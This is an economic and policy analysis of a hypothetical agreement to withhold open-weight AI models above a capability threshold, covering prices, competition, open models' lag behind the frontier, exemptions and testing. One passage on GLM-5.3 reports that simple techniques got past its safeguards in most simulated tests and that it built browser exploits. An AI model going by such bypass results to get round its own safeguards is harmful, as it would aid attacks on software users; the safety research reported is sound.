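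The average discount is also a poor guide to the models that the example agreement would affect. A capability threshold covers strong models, which generally take more computing to run. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) compared leading open models with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in July 2026 and found that the cheapest cost about 90 percent less, but the median cost only about 15 percent less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours openness, puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a capability index, at 60 percent of the price. A 40 percent saving still matters to a company with a large AI bill, but it is less than half of what the averages suggest.

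### How an open model limits closed prices

An open model can also save money for people who never use it. In a hypothetical example, hosts sell a strong open model at 2.5 per task, about what the computing costs. Customers value a closed model's better performance at an extra 3 per task. The closed firm can charge up to 5.5, because above that price customers would switch to the open model.

Now suppose the agreement keeps the strong open model unpublished. Hosts still sell a weaker open model at 2.5, but customers value the closed model's advantage over it at 6. The closed firm can charge up to 8.5, an increase of 55 percent. If the closed model also costs 2.5 to run, the firm's profit per task doubles from 3 to 6.

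Customers lose 3 per task whichever model they use. Those who rent the closed model pay 3 more, and those who use open models get a result worth 3 less for the same money. If the threshold stayed fixed, the loss would grow as closed models improved.

If the closed firm charged 5.4 while the strong open model was available, every customer in the example would rent the closed model. The open model would have no users, but only its availability would keep the closed firm from charging 8.5. Usage shares are therefore a poor measure of how open models affect competition. The analyst Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open models in the real market can set the price without winning market share.

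55 percent is an upper limit because the example leaves out other closed firms. Suppose a second firm sells a closed model at 6, and customers think it is worth 1 less than the leader's. The leader then can't charge more than 7, so withholding the open model raises the maximum price by 27 percent. If two closed firms had equally good models and undercut each other until they sold at cost, withholding would not raise the price at all. It would hurt only customers with another reason to want the weights, such as running the model on their own computers.

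Closed firms did not seem to compete much on price in 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price the whole time they were on sale. Weighted by use, the price of a closed model changed in 0.9 percent of weeks, compared with 10.5 percent for open models. The pattern was similar a year later, when overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) counted 732 price changes over 90 days, 709 of them on open-weight models.

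But those counts leave out the main way closed firms cut prices, which is to launch a cheaper model. In August 2026 OpenAI charged $4 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in September it launched GPT-6 Sol at $2. On 30 July it had also cut the price of an existing small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent, from $1 per million input tokens to 20 cents. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points to a chart OpenAI published with that cut, in which the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro would have offered better quality for the money than Luna at its old price.

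That is probably the clearest case of an open model forcing down a closed price, but it is only one case, and it involves a cheap model. Woolf also describes OpenAI and Anthropic responding to each other's price cuts, and on 22 September both launched cheaper models. Anthropic said its new model cost less partly because it needed less computing. Rivalry between closed firms, competition from open models and cheaper computing all push prices down, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. Market-wide averages don't help much to separate them. The average price of a paid token on OpenRouter fell 83 percent between early January and mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), but some of that fall could reflect customers moving to cheaper models.

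### How much people use open models, and what they save

Nagle and Yue found that open models handled about 20 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter in the middle of 2025 and brought in about 4 percent of the revenue. A year later they handled 69 percent of the tokens, by Tunguz's count. Vercel, which runs a similar gateway for businesses' applications, recorded an even faster rise. The monthly figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume*, Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and heise online (2026).

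| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | Vercel |
| June | 29% | under 4% | Vercel |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% | Vercel |
| August | 56% | 14% | Vaughan-Nichols |
| Reported in October | over 70% | not given | heise online |

The August shares imply that an average open-model token cost about 13 percent as much as a closed one. Customers seem to send a lot of routine work to open models and pay closed firms for the rest. But gateway users are not typical customers, since they have chosen a service that makes it easy to try different models. Gateway data also leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions and open models that companies run on their own machines.

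Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers across the market could have saved by switching from closed models to open ones. For each week in the summer of 2025, they looked for closed models on OpenRouter that cost more than some open model and scored worse on benchmarks. They calculated that switching from these models would have saved customers about 71 percent of spending on the platform. If the same percentage applied to the rest of the market, which they put at $35.1 billion for the year, customers could have saved $24.8 billion.

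The $24.8 billion measures savings that customers passed up while the open models were available, so it isn't an estimate of what withholding weights would cost. Nagle and Yue say those customers may have had good reasons, such as reliability, legal protection or the trouble of switching.

Their less prominent second estimate is more relevant here. They assumed that open models vanished and each user switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Those users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more per year, or 1 to 3.5 percent of market spending. The figure is low because few people used open models at the time and some closed models were also cheap.

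Even this estimate doesn't match what the example agreement would cost. It overstates the cost by removing every open model, when the agreement would remove only those above the threshold that a signatory would otherwise have published. But it also uses 2025 levels of usage, which have since multiplied, and assumes that closed models' prices would stay the same. Closed models took about 96 percent of the revenue, which would be $33.7 billion of a $35.1 billion market. If losing open competition let closed firms raise their prices by just 5 percent, and customers bought as much as before, those customers would pay almost $1.7 billion more, which is above the top of Nagle and Yue's range.

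### Companies that build on published weights

A company that downloads a model can train it further on its own data, shrink it to fit a phone or build it into a product that works without an internet connection.

Many developers build on published weights. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, recently counted more than 151,000 models derived from Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the site's records up to August 2025, covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. These counts don't separate successful products from students' experiments. Hugging Face (2026) describes developers adapting open models for thousands of applications, but it has an interest in the practice and doesn't estimate what the applications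 are worth. Nagle and Yue left adapted models out of their estimates and say these models could be worth more than everything they measured.

New developers also seem to enter the market by publishing weights. Demirer and colleagues counted 75 developers of open models and 10 developers of closed models on OpenRouter as of December 2025, and the number of closed developers hadn't changed since April. This suggests that a developer without a reputation finds it easier to attract users by giving a model away. It doesn't show that new developers needed anyone else's weights, since some of the 75 trained their models from scratch. A newcomer that signed the example agreement could no longer attract users by giving away its best models.

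The agreement would barely affect many companies that build on open models. Mozilla's report opens with a New Zealand broadcaster that makes speech models for Māori, and with East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants using a model small enough to run on a phone. No sensible threshold for hacking or biological weapons would cover these models. In Mozilla's survey of developers, only 17 percent cited poor model performance as a challenge with open models. More cited the cost of computing, security and maintenance. Those problems probably help explain why developers who use open models are 12 percentage points less likely to get them into finished products than developers who use closed ones.

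Software companies are more exposed. Demirer and colleagues compared the models people chose for different kinds of work and found that programmers used the most capable ones, with an average of 0.51 on the capability index, against 0.32 for translation. Programming also overlaps with the hacking skills tested under the example agreement, so a start-up that makes coding tools could lose access to the models it most wants. But even programmers mostly used models well below the best available, which scored above 0.7.

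Losing one publisher of model weights could matter a good deal because publishing is expensive. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must publish mainly for later gains. The estimate comes from a model of firms' decisions fitted to Hugging Face data, and is only as reliable as the model's assumptions. If it is roughly right, another developer may not start publishing when one stops.

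### Leaving a supplier

Customers of a closed model depend on one company to keep it available. Anthropic, for example, switched off two of its models in June 2026. If a host stops offering an open-weight model, customers can move to another host or run the model themselves. Replacing a closed model with a different one is harder because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another.

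In 2025 most business customers of Microsoft's cloud service still did nearly all their AI work with one model. Demirer and colleagues found that the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent two years later. But most of those customers still sent over 90 percent of their work to a single model, which suggests they were trying out alternatives rather than relying on them. These data may exaggerate loyalty, since Microsoft offered few of OpenAI's rivals at the time. OpenRouter users also seem to have mostly stayed with the same developer when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025. Use of the previous Claude model fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models barely changed.

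Customers moved much faster in 2026, at least on Vercel's gateway. DeepSeek's models handled less than 1 percent of the gateway's tokens in April, but by July only Anthropic's handled more. Among personal assistants, Google's share fell by more than half in one month while DeepSeek's more than tripled. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that its high-volume customers use over 30 models on average and show no loyalty to particular developers of open models. The figures count tokens, not companies, so a few large customers could account for much of the shift.

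The index that the data company Databricks publishes is also an imperfect measure of switching, because it counts every supplier a company has used since 20 July 2026. A company that tried a second supplier once and went straight back would still count as using two in November.

The signatories' customers could still move between closed firms or to a weaker open model, but they would lose the option of taking a top model to another host. Even customers who never use that option benefit from it, because a supplier has to offer better terms when it knows they can leave easily.

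### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, argues that a firm can profit by making something its competitors need more expensive. The competitors then have to charge more or sell less, which lets the firm raise its own price. This theory fits the example agreement better than the usual account of a cartel, in which competitors agree on a higher price, because each signatory sets its own prices. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rivals survive, whereas a firm that tries to bankrupt its rivals by selling below cost has to lose money first and hope to recover it later.

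Many rivals need published weights. Suppose a start-up sells contract-review software, and model prices are the same as before. Clients will pay 12 for a review by the closed model, 9 for one by the strong open model and 6 for one by the weak open model. The start-up's other costs are 4 per contract.

| Start-up's profit per contract | Strong open model published | Strong open model withheld |
|---|---|---|
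| Using the best open model | 9 − 2.5 − 4 = 2.5 | 6 − 2.5 − 4 = −0.5 |
| Renting the closed model | 12 − 5.5 − 4 = 2.5 | 12 − 8.5 − 4 = −0.5 |

If the strong open model is withheld, the start-up goes from a profit of 2.5 per contract to a loss of 0.5, whichever remaining model it uses. If the closed firm also sells contract reviews, it still pays 2.5 to run its own model, so with the same other costs it earns 5.5 per contract. It can take over the start-up's clients without lowering its price.

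If a closed firm didn't review contracts itself, the start-up would be only a customer, and driving it out of business would lose the firm a sale. The firm would do better to charge 8, which lets the start-up break even. The danger is therefore greatest where closed firms sell finished products as well as access to models, as they already do with chatbots and coding tools. Vipra and Korinek (2023) warned in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that producers of the leading models could extend their market power into the products that depend on them.

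The theory doesn't fit the example agreement perfectly. In the typical case, a firm buys up a scarce input or pays the supplier to cut off its rivals. Under the agreement, rivals' costs rise mainly because of the fifth firm's promise, and only if no outsider publishes a comparable model.

### Chips, data and distribution

A defender of the agreement could accept that open weights lower prices but doubt that withholding some of them matters much, on the grounds that other factors concentrate the industry whether or not weights are released.

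Vipra and Korinek conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than several could. Training a model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs very little, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost. A firm that trains several models can also spread some costs among them. The market may also concentrate because the first firm to succeed gets a head start and because talent, data and computing power are scarce. They expected intense competition among less capable models.

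Open weights don't remove most of these advantages. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud services that rent out chips. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Microsoft and Google can also put AI into products that people already use. Much of what customers save by using a free model could therefore go to these three companies.

The record since 2023 supports only part of this view. Few companies have entered the market for closed models, but no single firm has taken it over. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point in 2025. The number of hosts more than tripled in about a year, so computing power was not too concentrated for new hosts to get some, although many may rent chips from the same few cloud companies.

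Some customers can also avoid the cloud by running open models on their own hardware. According to Mozilla, the best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top of the capability index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. In October 2026 Meta published Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model. Patience reports that it runs on two desktop computers.

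Open weights can be worth keeping even where chips are a bottleneck. Suppose the cloud companies use their market power to raise the price of computing by 2 per task. In the earlier example, hosts would have to charge 4.5 for the strong open model, and the closed firm could charge up to 7.5. Publishing weights doesn't prevent that increase, but if the agreement removed the strong open model, the closed firm could charge up to 10.5. Customers would lose the same 3 per task as before, on top of the 2 they were already losing.

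Open weights may matter more if the market for frontier models tends towards monopoly, because an open model may then be the only close substitute left. Vipra and Korinek write that open-source models ease the problem of concentration but bring greater risks of misuse.

The argument about chips is more convincing as a warning about who pays for open models. Training a strong model costs so much that few companies can afford to give one away, and Vipra and Korinek note that large firms have an incentive to dominate open-source development. Customers then depend on a few rich companies to keep releasing open models, and if one signs the agreement, there may be nobody to replace it.

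## How much the threshold leaves open, now and later

Defenders of the example agreement say its threshold would stop only a few releases near the frontier, and start-ups could keep building on models below it. Whether those models would give start-ups enough to build on depends on how far open-weight models already trail the frontier and how quickly the frontier moves past the threshold.

### How far behind open models are

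Researchers measure the lag by taking an open-weight model, finding when a closed model first did as well, and counting the months in between. In 2026, their estimates ranged from about two to eight months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent day on which the leading model was not clearly better. On average, that day was four months earlier. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations, which is a fairly lenient test. When the open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

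The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag. It tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including hacking, software and mathematics, and placed it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own reported benchmarks would put it only two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests aren't public, which makes it hard for a developer to tune a model to them. On school mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44 and 78.

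Even for a single model, the estimated lag depends heavily on the tests. The Beijing company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

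The newest figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used another Artificial Analysis index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November, and it had grown by a day every day since because no better open model had appeared. Lags measured on release day therefore make open models look closer than they usually are. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

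All of these are lags in general ability, but the tests in the example agreement cover hacking skill and knowledge useful for biological weapons. The hacking lag can be shorter or longer than the general one. CAISI found GLM-5.2 only four months behind on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open models AISI tested in 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

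Kimi K3, the model that set off the dispute of July 2026, was much closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. Raschka puts it 95 days behind on the general index. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 attempts, it never ran code of the attacker's choosing on the target, the most serious kind of break-in. The leading models did so in 20 of 41 attempts on average. A narrow hacking test might therefore have allowed Moonshot to publish Kimi K3 when a test of general ability would not have.

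None of these studies measures a lag for biological weapons. Epoch AI also thinks its estimate may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models. Six months is a reasonable working figure, with three and eight months as plausible alternatives.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

Suppose a closed model passes the threshold at month 0 and the best open model trails it by L months. Without an agreement, the lag stays at L if open developers keep pace.

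Suppose a fixed threshold binds every developer in the world. This is stricter than the example agreement, which outsiders are free to ignore. The lag stays at L months until month L, because open models are still below the threshold. Open models then stop at the threshold while the frontier keeps advancing, so the lag grows by a month every month. At month t, the lag is the larger of L and t.

A moving threshold stays D months behind the frontier. Open models' lag then settles at the larger of D and L, where L is their lag without an agreement. If they would trail by six months anyway, a threshold three months behind the frontier has no effect, but one 12 months behind raises the lag to 12 months and keeps it there.

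The table uses a six-month lag. Its last row shows how far the frontier has moved beyond the fixed threshold, measured by the length of the tasks a model can do.

| | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag without an agreement | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Lag with a fixed threshold | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Lag with a threshold 12 months behind the frontier | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
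| Task length at the frontier, compared with the fixed threshold | 3 times | 10 times | 100 times |

On these assumptions, the defenders' claim is true for about six months and then becomes steadily less true. By the end of the two-year agreement, the best open model is effectively two years old.

The moving threshold can be stricter than the fixed one at first. With a lag of six months, the best open model at month 0 has already passed a threshold set 12 months behind the frontier. Nobody can publish a better one until month 6, so the lag starts growing immediately. Averaged over two years, the moving threshold adds 5.25 months to the lag, slightly less than the fixed one's 6.75. The difference would be much larger if the signatories renewed the agreement for another two years, because the fixed threshold would leave open models four years behind the frontier and the moving one would leave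 them one year behind.

Much also depends on where the signatories set a fixed threshold. Month 0 is when the frontier passes it, which may be well before anyone signs. If the five firms chose a score that closed models had reached a year before signing, open models would already have passed it too. The lag would start growing on the day of signing and reach 30 months when the agreement expired.

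A moving threshold creates a different problem because someone has to say where the frontier is. If D is six months, then judged by the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been too capable to publish, while judged by CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have been allowed by a comfortable margin. If the threshold follows models on public sale, a closed firm could also hold it down for everyone who publishes weights by delaying a model's release or selling the model only to selected customers.

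### What a month of lag is worth

The 100-fold figure is based on a doubling time from the evaluator METR, which reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and credits a model with the length at which it succeeds half the time. At that rate, the frontier task length grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months, which is about 3 at six months, 10 at 12 months and 100 at 24.

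Suppose a model at the threshold can do tasks that take a person eight hours. Two years later, the best closed model can do tasks that take about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, while open models can still only do eight-hour tasks.

But the agreement is responsible for only part of that difference, because open models would have trailed anyway. With a six-month lag and no agreement, they would have reached about 250 hours, so the fixed threshold has held them back by a factor of 32, not 100. The factor would be 57 with a three-month lag and 22 with an eight-month lag. Users of open models therefore lose more under a fixed threshold when open developers are better at keeping up.

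These numbers rest on the assumptions that the doubling time and the lag stay constant for two years, that everyone complies, and that publishers release models right up to the threshold. The assumption about the doubling time matters most. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and later models have beaten earlier projections. Over two years, an eight-month doubling time would put the frontier 8 times ahead of the threshold, and a 4.7-month one would put it 34 times ahead.

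Task length is also only a proxy for danger. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and someone planning a biological attack may need good advice on a few hard steps rather than weeks of unattended programming. Harm also doesn't rise in proportion to task length. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders in one of ten attempts. A model that succeeded every time would be much more dangerous, but we can't tell how much more from the length of the task. Commercial value doesn't rise in proportion to task length either, since a firm that needs a contract reviewed gains nothing from a model's ability to work unaided for 20 weeks.

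A lag measured in months can mislead because the capability gap it represents depends on how quickly task length doubles. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the model was about six months behind, less than earlier open models, but added that "the months are denser now". If task length doubles every eight months, a threshold that stays 12 months behind the frontier limits open models to tasks about a third as long as those the best closed models can do. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the same threshold limits them to tasks a tenth as long. So even a threshold that moves with the frontier can become harsher when progress accelerates.

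### Cheaper training brings in smaller developers

A fixed threshold affects more developers over time, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed to train a model that reaches it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that the computing needed falls about sixfold each year. If a model that just reaches the threshold takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train today, an equally good one would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used slightly more than the two-year figure to train V3 in 2024.

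A developer with a smaller computing budget, B, reaches the threshold after log(10²⁶/B) / log 6 years. With a budget of 10²⁵ operations, that takes about 15 months. With 10²⁴, it takes 31 months, by which time the example agreement has expired. A developer whose budget is growing would get there sooner.

Some developers may be moving faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later. They score 150 and 148 on Epoch AI's index, with overlapping margins of error. By these estimates, Kimi K2.5 used about 11 times less compute, whereas a sixfold yearly gain would have reduced compute by a factor of about 2.3 over that period.

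The comparison is rough because Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative and Kimi K2.5 may do better on benchmarks than in use. Distillation could also explain some of the saving. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* reports Anthropic's complaint that large-scale distillation lets rivals reproduce a model's capabilities with much less computing. If so, the savings go mainly to developers that follow a leader, including most of those a fixed threshold would stop.

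The model size needed for a given level of performance also falls over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. If the same is true of hacking and biology, then a year after the frontier passes the threshold, some of the models above it would run on a home computer. These would include models for companies that want to keep their data on their own machines and have no use for a frontier-sized model. By then, the defenders' first premise, that the withheld models are "few and near the frontier", would be wrong on both counts.

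### Amodei's reply to Gavin Baker

Dario Amodei has made the best-known argument that limits on frontier AI can help challengers. In August 2026 he posted on X a defence of Anthropic's approach to regulation, responding to comments the investor Gavin Baker had made on a podcast.

Amodei thinks whether regulation concentrates power depends on what the rules contain. He rejected what he called a "false choice" between using regulation to concentrate AI in a few hands and distributing it widely. Many people in Silicon Valley assume that regulation leads to regulatory capture and therefore concentrated power, but he wrote that fair institutions can spread power. He compared them to courts, which can feel elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does.

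He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. It supported SB 53, a California law that by his account completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue or training costs. Anthropic was ambivalent about SB 1047, an earlier California bill, and objected to its lower limit. The tests Anthropic has proposed to CAISI and the White House would be more rigorous for frontier models than for others. The statement *Pacing the Frontier*, at least as Anthropic would implement it, would slow the very best models without constraining those catching up. He wrote that this "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers", among whom he counted open-weight developers.

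Amodei also argued that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the rules are, because models improve with the resources that go into them. Open weights help somewhat but shift power towards whoever has the most chips. He thinks good rules could reduce the risks, constrain the frontier companies and still leave room for open weights. He therefore supported the Trump administration's reported approach of testing frontier models before release and open-weight models as they get closer to the frontier. He also liked Demis Hassabis's idea of an industry standards body.

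The argument works well for pacing. Suppose the leaders agree to advance at half their normal speed while a developer six months behind continues at full speed. After a year, the leaders have made six months of progress and the follower 12, so the follower has caught up. In practice the follower might slow too, especially if it learns from the leaders' models, but the lag should still shrink.

An agreement to withhold weights has the opposite effect. The closed leaders go on training and selling at full speed, and only the developers that publish weights have to stop. Over the same year, a fixed threshold raises the lag from six months to 12. A moving threshold doesn't slow the leaders either, wherever it is set. If it is closer to the frontier than open models are, nothing changes, and if it is further away, it holds back the developers that are catching up. Amodei was defending a different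 policy, with the opposite effect on challengers, so his argument doesn't support an agreement of this kind.

His support for testing open models "when they get closer to the frontier" is more relevant. It amounts to a testing threshold that moves with the frontier, so most small publishers would not face tests as long as they stayed well behind it.

### Exempting small developers

The example agreement has no exemption for small developers and doesn't need one, because it binds only the firms that sign it. But if it became law, or if cloud companies refused to host models above the threshold, someone would have to decide whether to exempt small publishers.

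A law that exempted developers with revenue under $500 million would have left out Z.ai, the developer it was most important to cover, even if it applied to Chinese companies. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. CAISI also reported that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and that its revenue had doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, it would not pass $500 million until 2028.

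Z.ai isn't small by every measure either. Its market value was about $65 billion in July 2026, so it could have raised the money for almost any test. Revenue is a particularly poor measure of what developers that give models away can afford, because they often have little revenue and a great deal of investors' money.

An exemption based on training compute has a different weakness, because it would cover more capable models each year as training methods improve. By Epoch AI's estimates, exempting every model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations would have covered most of the leading Chinese open models of 2025, as well as Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026. If methods improve sixfold each year, a model trained within that limit two years from now would be as capable as one that needs 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations today. Meanwhile, the capability threshold would apply to smaller and smaller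 developers. Legislators could lower the compute limit to offset the improvement in methods, but the exemption would then stop protecting the developers it was written for.

Both exemptions would help competition, but they would also let a developer publish a dangerous model if the developer was poor or efficient enough. The case for them therefore depends on small developers being unable to build such a model. That is doubtful now that the best open developers are three to eight months behind the frontier, though it may have been a safe assumption when frontier capabilities took years to reach smaller firms.

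### Who can afford the tests

The critics object that the cost of mandatory testing falls hardest on small publishers. A test costs roughly the same whoever built the model, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If a full set of tests cost $2 million, a figure invented for illustration, that would be 0.02 percent of annual revenue for a firm that earns $10 billion, about 2 percent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, and half of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $4 million.

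In the example agreement, the signatories fund the body that runs the tests, and outsiders pay nothing. The objection applies if testing becomes compulsory for everyone, as Amodei wants for sufficiently capable models. It is weaker if a cheap preliminary test can clear models obviously below the threshold, since a start-up with a small translation model would then pay little. But if the threshold is fixed, the preliminary test becomes less useful over time, because as training gets cheaper, more small developers build models close enough to the threshold to need the full tests.

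The same test can also be harder for an open model to pass than for a closed one. A tester can reasonably take a closed model's safeguards into account. But users can remove an open model's safeguards, so its publisher has to show that the model is safe without them. That may mean testing how the model behaves after someone has retrained it to do harm.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* describes a June 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote that the release of models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". Nobody can reverse the release of an open model, so a regulator has to be right the first time and would probably insist on more testing beforehand. That burden arises because publication is permanent, whatever the publisher's size, so an exemption for small firms would not remove it.

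Axios predicted that the essay would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. In August, according to Fortune, David Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for long queues. The comparison is a fair warning about delay, because an open model has only a few months before a better one replaces it, and a long wait for a test could use up much of that time. But every driver has to pass a driving test, while a threshold near the frontier would require full tests of only a few models, at least at first.

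### Safety favours a fixed threshold

On the evidence so far, a threshold that rises as stronger models are built would be better for competition, particularly if the agreement might be renewed. But a model does not become less dangerous because someone else has built a stronger one.

GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave it security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws they repaired and built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page, and the existence of better closed models offered no protection.

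In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could build sophisticated attacks without help. Five months later, the company's researchers reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3 had strong capabilities of the same kind, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. A threshold set 12 months behind the frontier would have delayed GLM-5.3's release until about the spring of 2027, and then allowed it.

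The example agreement would eventually allow it too, because it expires. Take a model that just reaches the threshold, and suppose open models would otherwise trail by six months. Without an agreement, somebody publishes it at month 6. With a threshold 12 months behind the frontier, that happens at month 12, and with a fixed threshold it happens when the agreement ends at month 24. The fixed threshold therefore delays publication by 18 months and the moving one by six. The problem with the fixed threshold is that developers could publish everything they had withheld on the day it lapsed. Open models would then advance by 18 months at once, which at METR's doubling time means they could complete tasks 32 times longer.

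The value of a delay depends on how people use it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. There is some evidence that defenders do this. Anthropic reports that the organisations it gave Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A hacking model can therefore become somewhat less dangerous over time, as long as defenders keep working. The Firefox experiment shows the limits of this, because GLM-5.3 exploited flaws that had already been found and fixed, and software makers publish new fixes all the time.

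A six-month delay helps defenders very little in biology, because the human body can't be patched like software and a vaccine or treatment may take years. The argument for a fixed threshold is therefore much stronger there. Such a threshold should also harm competition less, because few commercial products need knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, whereas coding tools need much the same skills as hacking.

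A developer can't always choose which skills a strong model has. A model that learns enough biology to be useful to a drug company may also learn enough to fail the weapons test. Unless developers can remove the dangerous knowledge before release, a fixed threshold for biology could prevent the release of models that people want for entirely different work.

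## Whether developers outside the agreement would undo it

A threshold can hold open models back for two years only if every developer able to pass it withholds the weights of models above it, but the example agreement binds five developers. The fastest outside developer willing to publish its weights matters most, because slower ones change very little after that release.

### Who publishes the strongest weights

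At least eight developers published strong open-weight models in 2026 or announced that they would.

| Developer | Recent model | Distance behind the frontier | Would it sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Unlikely |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.4 | Not measured; Barry put the earlier GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months in hacking | Unlikely |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 to 8 months, depending on the tests | Unlikely |
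| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, weights promised in July | Second only to Claude Fable 5, by Alibaba's account | Unlikely |
| Amazon (US) | Ergo | 177 days | Possibly |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark Open | Further than GLM-5.3 | Possibly |
| Reflection (US) | Beam | Further than Muse Spark Open | Unlikely |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 4, weights not out by mid-October | Further than Muse Spark Open | Unlikely |

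The distances come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable. Raschka gives the two figures in days, for 3 December. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) gives the ranking of the Meta, Reflection and Mistral models. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Alibaba's claim.

The last column is a judgement about incentives. An American firm that joins a voluntary safety scheme earns goodwill in Washington. That wouldn't attract Chinese developers, according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026): "China doesn't care about that." Moonshot also has a commercial reason to publish its weights. Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) reports that days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped accepting new subscribers. Other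 companies can serve those customers if they have the weights.

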